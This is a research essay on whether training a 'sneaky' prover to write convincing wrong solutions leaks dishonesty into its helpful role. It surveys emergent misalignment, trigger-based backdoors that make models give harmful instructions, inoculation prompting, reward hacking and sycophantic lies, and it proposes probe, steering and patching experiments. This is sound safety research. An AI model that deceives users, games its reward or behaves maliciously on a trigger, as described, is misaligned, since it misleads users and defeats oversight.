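When the sneaky role earns a reward for a convincing wrong solution, training adjusts weights that the helpful role also uses. If the reward strengthens a feature that both roles share, the helpful role should become less honest too. But the model might learn to deceive only when the prompt includes the sneaky paragraph, in which case the helpful role should change little. The late drop in the helpful prover's accuracy might come from training the sneaky role, but the reward formula could also explain it, so other models provide better evidence.

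Sharing weights doesn't make leakage inevitable. Suppose *J* is the average reward in the sneaky role and *D* is how often the helpful role misleads its reader. A small training step of size η that raises *J* changes *D* by about

$$\Delta D \approx \eta\,\nabla J \cdot \nabla D,$$

where each gradient ∇ lists how sensitive a quantity is to each weight. If *J* and *D* depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the dot product is close to zero and nothing leaks. If strengthening one feature raises both, the dot product is positive and the helpful role gets worse.

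### Two ways to leak

Emergent misalignment is a kind of leakage in which training on a narrow task changes the model's behavior on other tasks. It could happen through *persona corruption*, in which every role the model plays gets worse, or through *role miscasting*, in which prompts that used to bring out the Assistant now bring out a worse character. In a prover, corruption would make the helpful role careless about the truth, while miscasting would make the sneaky role answer some prompts meant for the helpful one.

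Researchers have looked for both in open-weight models, including ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For 48 to 200 roles per family, they computed a persona vector before and after narrow fine-tuning. The difference between the two is the role's drift, *d*. They then measured how far each role had drifted along the original model's Assistant Axis, *a*, and compared the Assistant with the typical role:

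$$\text{excess} = d_{\text{Assistant}}\cdot a \;-\; \operatorname{median}_r\,(d_r\cdot a)$$

A negative excess means that the Assistant has moved away from its own end of the axis by more than most roles have.

Most of the movement was a single shift common to all the roles. This looks like corruption, but it may be a by-product of any narrow training, because a control model that stayed aligned after its fine-tuning shifted too. The excess is more informative because, within each family, the models with the most negative excess also gave the most misaligned answers, as one would expect from miscasting. This evidence is thin, since each family had only three to five fine-tuned models and only the Qwen results were statistically significant. Steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama.

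The helpful prover is probably close to the default Assistant, so if the Assistant is unusually easy to shift, training the sneaky role could change the helpful role a great deal. However, the Assistant may have shifted the most because it was the role that gave the bad answers when these models were fine-tuned. In a prover, the sneaky role gives the bad answers, so if the helpful role shifted as far as the sneaky one, that would be much better evidence of leakage than a shift common to every role.

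### From characters in stories to the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) avoids this problem because the characters who misbehave in its training data are human. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the other stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good.

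The researchers then tested the model in ordinary chats about new subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude and 0% when the user stayed polite. With rude users, a model trained only on the benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations. The trait had passed from the fictional characters to the Assistant, although fewer than 2% of the stories contained it.

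Another experiment tested which characters' habits the Assistant adopts. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a helpful character and half with a contrasting one. When someone told them not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the others about crows. A second version of the data swapped the animals. When the contrasting character was dismissive, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. The gap was smaller for the other contrasting characters, one of whom was a saboteur who only seemed helpful. A system prompt that made the model dismissive, sarcastic or a saboteur reversed the preference. The model had evidently learned both habits and associated each with a kind of character.

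This "affinity effect" is a concern for a prover because, if traits pass more easily between similar characters, leakage should increase as the sneaky role's style approaches the helpful role's. But the similarity in the stories came from how the characters behaved, without the explicit label for a dishonest mode that a prover's prompt includes. That label may keep the roles distinct even when their solutions look alike.

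### Triggers

Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment is also evidence for containment, since one version of their training produced misalignment only when a trigger was present. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same kind, trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special string and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the string was present and aligned answers when it was absent.

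Su and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to be malicious after a trigger, and their results show how sharply the two roles can separate. Both models received harmful requests framed to suit the evil character. With the trigger, the Llama model provided usable harmful instructions for 89% of the requests and the Qwen model for 95%. Without it, they refused 95% and 97% of malicious requests, respectively.

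### Asking for the bad behaviour

A prompt can also keep a behaviour from spreading to other prompts when the training data has no good examples to contrast with the bad ones. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then test it without that instruction. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

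Inoculation prompting can also reduce emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but was rarely misaligned on other subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts lowered the misalignment rates of three models with 6.9 billion parameters from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

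There is also some evidence from reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Two Qwen models trained with an added instruction used the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment when Anthropic used inoculation prompts in its own reinforcement learning. However, inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking itself in reinforcement learning, according to a summary of later work in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

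Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. If a model already writes insecure code when asked, training it on examples that ask for such code should change its general behaviour less. This explanation predicts that the instruction must describe the trait to work. As predicted, an instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues, whose separate paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that draw out the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards.

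Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for this effect inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each evil response in their training data, they calculated the direction in which training would push the model's activations, then took its cosine with the evil persona vector. The average cosine was 0.0145 with neutral instructions and 0.0023 with instructions to be evil, so the evil instructions removed most of the push towards the evil persona. After training with the evil instructions, the model's evil score was 31.6 out of 100, compared with 91.7 without any protection. Using random sentences or neutral instructions instead left at least 95% of the trait in place.

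The smaller push does not fully explain inoculation, which still worked when Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point to a simpler possibility, that a model can learn to show a trait only when the fixed training prompt is present, even if that prompt is arbitrary. Grant and colleagues' results with neutral prompts are evidence against this as a general account. But the same team also found that most of the evil behavior that remained after inoculation disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. An inoculation prompt therefore seems to reduce what the model learns and to tie some of the rest to the training context.

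### How completely a prompt contains the behaviour

If training ties a behaviour to a context, a similar context might bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by asking their fine-tuned models ordinary questions, then similar questions with a cue from the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
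| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to a sneaky prover, because the prover's prompt is framed as a study aid. In GPT-4.1, the educational purpose hid some of the misalignment rather than removing it, and the hidden misalignment appeared when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect (0.3%).

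Inoculation prompts have the same weakness, and the cues that trigger the behavior can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then tested the models with the formatting request that had accompanied those answers in training. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt in training, only very similar prompts triggered the behavior, so the range of triggers depends on details that nobody yet knows how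 to control.

If wording that resembles the training prompt can release the bad behaviour, a prover's helpful prompt could plausibly release it too. The helpful prompt is the sneaky prompt with one paragraph removed, so it is closer to the training prompt than anything in these experiments except the training prompt itself.

Training on a model's own answers can make the gate more reliable. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. With that prompt, the model was misaligned on other questions 21.6% of the time if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also no longer showed any misalignment when given prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning. This result is encouraging because a prover also learns from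 its own answers, but the same change did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

Training on written reasoning also reduced misalignment. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned in 3.1% of answers after training on wrong answers that included their reasoning, and in 6.3% when researchers removed the reasoning. Reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" may give the model an innocent explanation for the error. A prover that writes only a finished solution would lack this protection.

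### Where a sneaky prompt stops being an inoculation

The sneaky paragraph is much like an inoculation prompt. It asks for the flaw, so the wrong solutions that follow are not evidence that the model is dishonest in general. The model can earn the reward by following the instruction well, without becoming less truthful. If training taught the model only to follow that instruction, the helpful role should be fairly safe.

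Inoculation usually doesn't train the good behaviour on prompts that don't request the bad one, whereas a prover is trained in its helpful role in half of its episodes. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested supervised training that covers both cases. They trained models on data in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. The other 5% had only the wanted trait. Their method adds a request for the unwanted trait to the mixed examples. It puts the clean examples under varied ordinary prompts and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training.

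In all six of their model and trait combinations, this reduced leakage compared with putting the request on every example. Repeating the clean examples with the request still on them helped less, so the contrast between prompts matters as well as the amount of good data. The models still showed the unwanted trait when prompted for it. This is roughly what one would want from a prover, whose helpful role should stay clean without making the sneaky role unavailable.

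Dymkiewicz and colleagues also introduced labelling errors. Leakage rose substantially when some examples under ordinary prompts contained the unwanted trait, but examples without the trait had little effect when placed under prompts requesting it. The original prover game's signed reward can cause an error similar to the first kind, since it sometimes favours a persuasive wrong solution in the helpful role. A prover trained that way might leak because of mistakes in its helpful reward, even if the sneaky reward did no harm. The correctness-gated reward doesn't have this flaw, so comparing provers trained with each reward could help separate these explanations.

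Opposite rewards also change what leakage looks like. If the helpful reward is *K*, a step that trains both roles equally changes the helpful role's dishonesty by about

$$\Delta D \approx \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(\nabla J + \nabla K)\cdot\nabla D.$$

Training on the sneaky reward may make the helpful role more deceptive, but training on the helpful reward should make it less deceptive, as long as that reward penalises misleading solutions. The two effects could cancel, and the helpful role would then look unaffected by the sneaky reward. On subjects where the helpful role gets no training, such as advice about money, nothing would counteract the sneaky reward's effect. A prover could therefore remain honest about mathematics while becoming less honest on other subjects.

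The sneaky prompt also doesn't fully describe what earns reward. It calls for a subtle flaw, but the reward keeps rising as the flaw becomes harder for one particular verifier to catch. Inoculation should be better at containing behavior the prompt already elicits than a skill the model has yet to learn. Mallen observes that quite general inoculation prompts have worked in reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, while supervised fine-tuning has needed specific ones. The sneaky prompt's vagueness may therefore matter less than it would in fine-tuning.

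Small effects of the deceptive training on the helpful role could build up over a long run. The main prover runs limit this by resetting the weights after each round, but a developer who kept the same weights throughout would not have that safeguard.

### A shared feature behind a gate

Suppose an experiment found no leakage at all. It would be tempting to conclude that the two roles use separate features, but a shared feature can produce the same result. Let *s* be the strength of a deception feature that the model also uses for other lies, and let *g*, between 0 and 1, be how far the helpful prompt lets that feature affect the output. If the helpful role's dishonesty is

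$$D = g\,s,$$

then strengthening the feature by Δ*s* raises *D* by *g*Δ*s*. When *g* is zero, the helpful role's behaviour doesn't change however strong the feature becomes. If the sneaky role had its own separate feature, the helpful role's behaviour would not change either. The shared-knowledge hypothesis also allows this outcome, since the prompt could reverse the use of the right answer without altering the answer itself.

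Several results suggest that emergent misalignment involves a shared feature that a cue can switch on. When Dubiński and colleagues supplied a cue, their models gave harmful advice, lied and endorsed extreme views on many subjects, beyond the narrow behaviour they were trained on. This would be surprising if the cue had switched on a single isolated skill. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work on models trained to switch language after a trigger, where the trigger used many of the same components that normally represent the output language. Su and colleagues found that responses that activated the evil persona vector more strongly tended to be more evil, which also fits a trigger that turns on a character the model could already represent.

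*Where is the Mind?* (2026) generalises this idea by proposing that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that activate large sets of behaviours already encoded in the weights. The sneaky paragraph would set such a direction early on, and the resulting deception would come from the behaviours it activates. The proposal also implies that steering too late should fail, because the model's course would already be set. That could explain why subtracting a persona from a trained model sometimes has much less effect than removing it during training.

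A prover's deception is narrower than an evil character's, so these results may not carry over. A model could learn to make deliberate errors in a sum without activating any broad feature, and its helpful role would look just as unaffected. Lower accuracy in the helpful role would not show that it had become more deceptive, because the model might have lost some arithmetic ability or learned from a badly designed reward.

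Only the model's activations could distinguish a shared feature behind a gate from separate features. Directions found from lies on other subjects should become active only in the sneaky role if the feature is shared, and in neither role if the features are separate. Activations can also reveal a change before behaviour does, as when the toxic persona feature rose in models that still gave no misaligned answers. A helpful prover could have changed in the same way and still passed every accuracy test.

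## A test for a trained helpful and sneaky prover

No published study seems to have compared a trained prover's activations in its helpful and sneaky roles. The experiment that would decide between the three hypotheses is therefore only a proposal, although most of its parts are similar to work done on other models.

Varying role and correctness separately is a better design than comparing wrong sneaky solutions with right helpful ones. Those two groups differ in their prompts, in whether the answer is correct, and in whether the model is deceiving anyone, so a difference in activations could come from any of the three.

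### Four groups of solutions

A researcher samples many solutions to each problem in both roles and sorts them into four groups.

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful-correct (HC) | Helpful-incorrect (HI), an ordinary mistake |
| Sneaky | Sneaky-correct (SC), a failure to plant an error | Sneaky-incorrect (SI), the possible deception |

Comparing solutions to the same problem keeps the subject and difficulty fixed. If each label stands for a group's average activation, three directions follow:

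$$\text{role} = SC - HC, \qquad \text{error} = HI - HC,$$

$$\text{interaction} = (SI - SC) - (HI - HC)$$

The role direction captures what the sneaky prompt changes even when the answer is right. The error direction captures what accompanies an ordinary mistake. The interaction is what a wrong answer adds in the sneaky role beyond what it adds in the helpful role. The obvious comparison, SI − HC, is the sum of all three directions.

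Suppose each activation has three numbers and the averages are HC = (0, 0, 0), HI = (0, 1, 0), SC = (2, 0, 0) and SI = (2, 1, 1.5). The role direction is then (2, 0, 0), the error direction (0, 1, 0) and the interaction (0, 0, 1.5). The obvious contrast, SI − HC, is (2, 1, 1.5), with length 2.69. Its cosine is 2/2.69 = 0.74 with the role axis and 1.5/2.69 = 0.56 with the interaction axis, so the contrast mostly measures which prompt the model received.

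A probe that used this contrast as its direction would score HC at 0, HI at 1, SC at 4 and SI at 7.25. With a threshold halfway between HC and SI, it would flag SC, the correct sneaky solution, as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues argue that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Comparing the four groups can test part of this claim, because a probe that detects only the instruction should score SC as high as SI.

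If the sneaky prompt activates an untrustworthy persona, that persona is probably present during correct steps too. Its features would then contribute to the role direction and largely cancel out of the interaction, so a researcher who looked only at the interaction could miss the persona. Running the starting model under both prompts, before any prover training, would show how much of the role direction comes from the prompt alone.

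Correct sneaky solutions are the hardest to collect. In the runs by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky role's accuracy fell below 10% during each round. About a third of problems also produced only right or only wrong solutions in 128 attempts, so those problems could not supply a full set of groups. If the groups are equally variable, the expected squared error in the interaction is proportional to

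$$\frac{1}{n_{HC}} + \frac{1}{n_{HI}} + \frac{1}{n_{SC}} + \frac{1}{n_{SI}}.$$

If the SC group had 50 solutions and each of the other groups had 1,000, SC would account for 87% of the error, so collecting more helpful solutions would barely reduce it.

One remedy is to replay existing solutions under the other role's prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar for trivia, pairing instructions to lie and instructions to tell the truth with both honest and deceptive answers, so that the instruction and the answer's honesty were uncorrelated. Replaying also removes differences in wording between the roles, but the prover is then reading a solution it did not choose. The experiment therefore needs both replayed solutions and solutions the prover wrote in its original role. A direction that appears only in replayed text would be weak evidence about how the prover deceives.

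It also matters where in the solution activations are measured. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst portion stayed very poor, so the flaws had become more localised. One solution from a late round calculates how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to 4 gallons instead of 3, and so puts each flatmate's share at $100 instead of $75. Averaging activations over the whole solution would dilute any signal at the division. The best place to measure is the token just before the wrong number, where the text so far is still correct.

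### Why the interaction is only a candidate for deception

Rearranging the formula for the interaction gives

$$\text{interaction} = (HC + SI) - (HI + SC).$$

HC and SI are the solutions that fit their roles, and HI and SC are the ones that don't. The interaction could therefore represent doing what the prompt asks, or expecting a reward, with no deception involved. More data of the same kind cannot fix this. Let *R* be 1 in the sneaky role, *E* be 1 for a wrong answer, *D* be 1 for a deception and *F* be 1 for a solution that fits its role. If every SI solution is a deception and nothing else is, then in all four groups

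$$F = 1 - R - E + 2D.$$

An analysis that controls for role and error cannot distinguish role fit from deception. This is a serious problem because the hypothesis of shared knowledge and values predicts a direction for role fit. Earlier deception probes have also failed to separate honesty from following instructions.

The two roles may also make different kinds of errors. If the helpful role makes arithmetic slips and the sneaky role misreads problems, the interaction will include that difference. The researcher can reduce this effect by pairing errors of the same type. The model may also be role-playing rather than deceiving, as Smith and colleagues warn about prompted deception in general.

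A perfect probe score can still be ambiguous. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gemma-3-12B played a deceptive character who usually promised to cooperate and then defected. The game reversed each player's chosen action 10% of the time, so some promises were broken by accident. Among 1,261 rounds with a promise, a probe separated the planned betrayals from 25 accidental ones with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier given only facts from the prompt reached 0.76.

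Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the activations encode deceptive intent. But they read the activations at the token where the model states its action, so the probe may have detected only the choice between "defect" and "cooperate". Their comparison corresponds to SI − SC without the HI − HC term. Testing the same probe on a neutral character that openly announces its defections would help supply the missing term.

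### Checking that the prover knows the answer

An SI solution is deceptive only if the model had the right answer available. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might learn to give that reply by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

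The ten-attempt check that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for exam questions would also work here. The prover would have to solve a problem correctly in all ten attempts, under a prompt that mentions neither role. A prover that solves a problem 74% of the time would pass with a probability of 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%, so the check rejects most problems that the prover solves by luck.

Passing shows that the model can find the answer, but it might not have done so while writing the sneaky solution. A truth probe could help check this, although Cooney and colleagues note that this is circular because demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. A researcher should at least train the truth probe separately from the deception probe under test, on different data.

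The check also makes it harder to get both clear deceptions and honest mistakes from the same problems, because a prover that solves a problem ten times out of ten will rarely get it wrong in the helpful role.

### The decoupled game as a testbed

The decoupled game that Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026 avoids this conflict. The faithful translator keeps the separate solver's answer even if it is wrong. The sneaky translator also receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

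This supplies many cases for every group except SC, which still requires replayed text or early checkpoints. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the solver was right on 57.0%. The translator's correct solutions provide HC, and its errors provide about 440 cases of HI. It was trained from Llama-2-7b-chat, which solved only 9.6% of the problems before that training, so it probably doesn't recognise most of the errors it copies. The sneaky translator always has the truth in its prompt. Kim and Lee also sampled 16 solver solutions per problem for training, which would often give both right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

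Some of the resulting pairs match very closely. On the library book problem, the faithful translator in the eighth round skips the same addition as the sneaky one, but gives 168 instead of 126. When it reaches the word "Answer", the model has written almost the same text in both roles.

The game needs some changes before it can serve as a clean test. Both translators should receive the true answer, because only the sneaky one does now, and the role direction would therefore include the effect of having that answer in the prompt. The prompts also state the translators' goals as "CLARITY" and "DECEPTION", and neutral role names would make it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting those words.

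The method of fine-tuning matters too. Kim and Lee used a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

For an input *x*, the rank-one adapter adds (*a* · *x*)*b* to the matrix's output. Training can make the two roles use different amounts of *b*, but it cannot give them different directions within that matrix. The method therefore guarantees some sharing between the roles, and a fair test of separate representations needs a higher-rank adapter or full fine-tuning. The test should probably also use a larger model, since deception probes have transferred poorly in small ones.

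### Knowing deception in the helpful role

To separate deception from role fit, the experiment needs cases where the helpful role gives a false answer despite having the true one. The decoupled game can produce these cases if the faithful translator receives a wrong solution along with the true answer. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep the solution's answer, so it should copy the error whether or not it also receives the true answer. The output is wrong and fits the role in both conditions, but it contradicts information given to the model only when the true answer is included. If a direction separates the two conditions, role fit cannot explain the difference.

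The extra number in the prompt might confound the comparison. To control for this, another prompt could include the answer to a different problem, labelled as such. Copying an error when instructed to also may not count as deception, because the translator may treat the task as transcription.

In sycophantic replies, by contrast, the assistant's role does not call for the falsehood. One part of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set pairs a prompt for a "helpful math assistant" with a user who suggests a wrong answer. In one example, Aron vacuums for 30 minutes three times a week and dusts for 20 minutes twice a week. The assistant privately calculates the correct total of 130 minutes but agrees with the user's guess of 135. In the honest examples, the assistant does the same kind of correct working and then gives the correct answer. A prover could process both the honest and sycophantic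 versions in its helpful role.

If the interaction direction is strongly active for both the informed copies and the sycophantic replies but weak for ordinary mistakes, deception becomes a much better explanation than role fit. If the test fails only on the sycophantic replies, the result is less informative, because models seem to represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods.

### Measurements

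The researcher can test probe transfer by training a deception probe on lies about other subjects and checking whether it scores the prover's sneaky incorrect solutions (SI) above its helpful incorrect ones (HI). Both groups contain wrong answers, so falsehood alone cannot explain a difference. Comparing scores on sneaky correct (SC) and helpful correct (HC) solutions shows how much the probe responds to the role. To test transfer in the other direction, the researcher trains a probe on SI and HI solutions, with matched SC and HC solutions as extra negatives. If the representation is shared, this probe should detect lies to customers.

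Truth probes need the same two-way test. A probe trained in the helpful role is tested on the sneaky role's activations for two inserted statements, that Shawna's father is 45 and that he is 36. A second probe is trained in the sneaky role and tested in the helpful role. For preference probes, the baseline is the correlation between the two roles' own preferences, as in the work of Gilg and colleagues.

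**Cosine similarity.** The interaction direction can then be compared with directions from lies on other subjects. Shuffled labels give a fairer baseline than the chance level for random vectors. The researcher randomly reassigns the group labels within each problem, recomputes the interaction and repeats this many times. Noise also lowers the cosine between directions that really are similar. If independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of ρ<sub>1</sub> for the prover and ρ<sub>2</sub> for the other lies, a corrected value is

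$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}.$$

An observed cosine of 0.30, with ρ<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and ρ<sub>2</sub> = 0.9, becomes 0.45. The small SC group makes a low ρ<sub>1</sub> likely.

**SAE features.** A sparse autoencoder can show which features make up a shared direction. The researcher ranks features by their interaction in the prover and, separately, by their increase during lies elsewhere, then compares the top of the two rankings. Two random lists of 100 features from a dictionary of 131,072 would share 0.08 features on average, so sharing even three would be unusual. However, frequently active features are more likely to appear on both lists, so the baseline should use random features that are active equally often. A small overlap is weaker evidence against sharing than a large overlap is for it, because an autoencoder can split one concept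 into several features.

**Steering and removal.** Subtracting a direction found in other lies tests whether the sneaky prover's errors depend on it. Only a return to the right answer should count, since general damage can also replace one wrong answer with another. Adding the direction in the helpful role should produce convincing errors on problems the prover knows how to solve. Luikham's design is a good template because it steers in both directions and includes random controls. The best positions for steering and for reading may differ, so they need separate searches.

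Steering might work only by making the model ignore the whole sneaky prompt. To check, the researcher can add a harmless request to that prompt, such as ending every solution with a particular word. If the steered model stops making the error but still adds the word, it is not ignoring the whole prompt.

Testing the shared-knowledge hypothesis requires a different intervention, activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Changing Aliya's age from 3 to 4 would change the age of Shawna's father from 45 to 60. Suppose the researcher copies the internal representation of 60 into a sneaky run on the original problem. A prover that uses the right answer to choose a wrong one should now avoid 60, and it might even write 45, which it had avoided before. If patching changes the answer in the helpful role but changes nothing in the sneaky role, the sneaky errors probably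 don't depend on that representation.

**Training rounds.** The researcher repeats these measurements at checkpoints within each round and on each round's final prover. Every round begins from the same weights, so directions from the starting model provide a fixed reference. Late rounds are especially useful because a small classifier can barely tell the two roles' text apart by then. If an outside deception probe still separates SI from HI in those rounds, style is an unlikely explanation. The cosine between the gradients of the helpful and sneaky rewards could also show when training one role starts to interfere with the other.

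### Provers that have only a sneaky role

A prover trained only in the sneaky role shows what deceptive training does when the same weights aren't also trained for a helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues trained such provers with both of their main rewards. They also trained provers whose reward was just the verifier's score, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The shared, sneaky-only and helpful-only provers should start from the same weights and train against the same fixed verifier. Because the shared prover spends half its training in the helpful role, the sneaky-only prover should stop after the same number of sneaky episodes as the shared one. The verifier must be weak enough to fool. With a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, no sneaky-only attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

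If the same outside deception direction becomes active in both the shared and sneaky-only provers, its use does not depend on sharing weights with a helpful role. If the shared prover's helpful role changes in a way that the helpful-only prover doesn't, the sneaky training is a likely cause. Giving the sneaky-only prover the helpful prompt would also show how far deception spreads without a helpful reward to counteract it.

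The control also helps in studying knowledge. A shared prover must keep the ability to do arithmetic to earn rewards in the helpful role, while a sneaky-only prover can lose it and still earn rewards. If a truth probe works in the shared prover but fails in the sneaky-only one, even when retrained on it, that would suggest that the helpful role preserves the knowledge.

A prover trained only to be sneaky may deceive differently from one trained in both roles. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a model trained only to attack settled into a few repeated patterns, while a model trained to both attack and defend produced more varied attacks. A sneaky-only prover might similarly rely on one type of flaw, so the researcher would have to compare solutions that contain the same type of flaw.

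Provers rewarded only for convincing the verifier are a useful additional case. They have no sneaky prompt, so activity along an outside deception direction could not be a response to an instruction to deceive. But these provers might believe their wrong answers, so they need the same knowledge check.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Measurement | Shared deception representation | Separate representations | Shared knowledge and values |
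|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe from other subjects | Scores SI above HI, and knowing falsehoods above mistakes in the helpful role | Near chance on both tests | Near chance once role fit and knowledge are matched |
| Truth probe trained in the helpful role | May work in the sneaky role | May work in the sneaky role | Still marks the right answer in the sneaky role |
| Cosine between the interaction and other lies | Above the level for shuffled labels | At the level for shuffled labels | Low once role fit is removed |
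| SAE features | General deception features in SI, or persona features throughout the sneaky role | Features specific to planting errors in mathematics | Features for the right answer and for role fit in both roles |
| Subtracting a direction from other lies | Restores right answers | Leaves the errors in place | Leaves the errors in place, but patching the right answer changes them |
| Later rounds | The same deception direction returns | The direction may change with each round | The truth probe keeps working in both roles |
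| Sneaky-only provers | The same deception direction appears | The direction may differ between provers | Knowledge may fade without the helpful reward |

These predictions can overlap. A prover could keep the right answer in both roles and also use a general deception feature, so a successful truth probe would not rule out a shared deception representation. The strongest evidence for the shared-knowledge hypothesis would be a truth probe that transfers, a patched answer that changes the error, and no contribution from outside deception directions.

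If a deception probe scores SC as high as SI, the scores could reflect either an untrustworthy persona or a response to the prompt. Using neutral role names would help distinguish the two, as would checking whether the same features appear when the model plays a harmless character. An AUROC near 0 for a truth probe in the sneaky role is also ambiguous until the researcher retrains the probe on both roles.

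If every outside probe fails, the prover may have a separate representation, or the probes may be too weak. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher should test the probes on ordinary lies told by the same trained prover. If they detect those lies but fail on SI, the result would support separate representations, but only if probes trained on several kinds of lie also fail on SI. A prover-specific probe that worked on new mathematics problems would strengthen the case by showing that the activations contain a signal the other probes did not detect.
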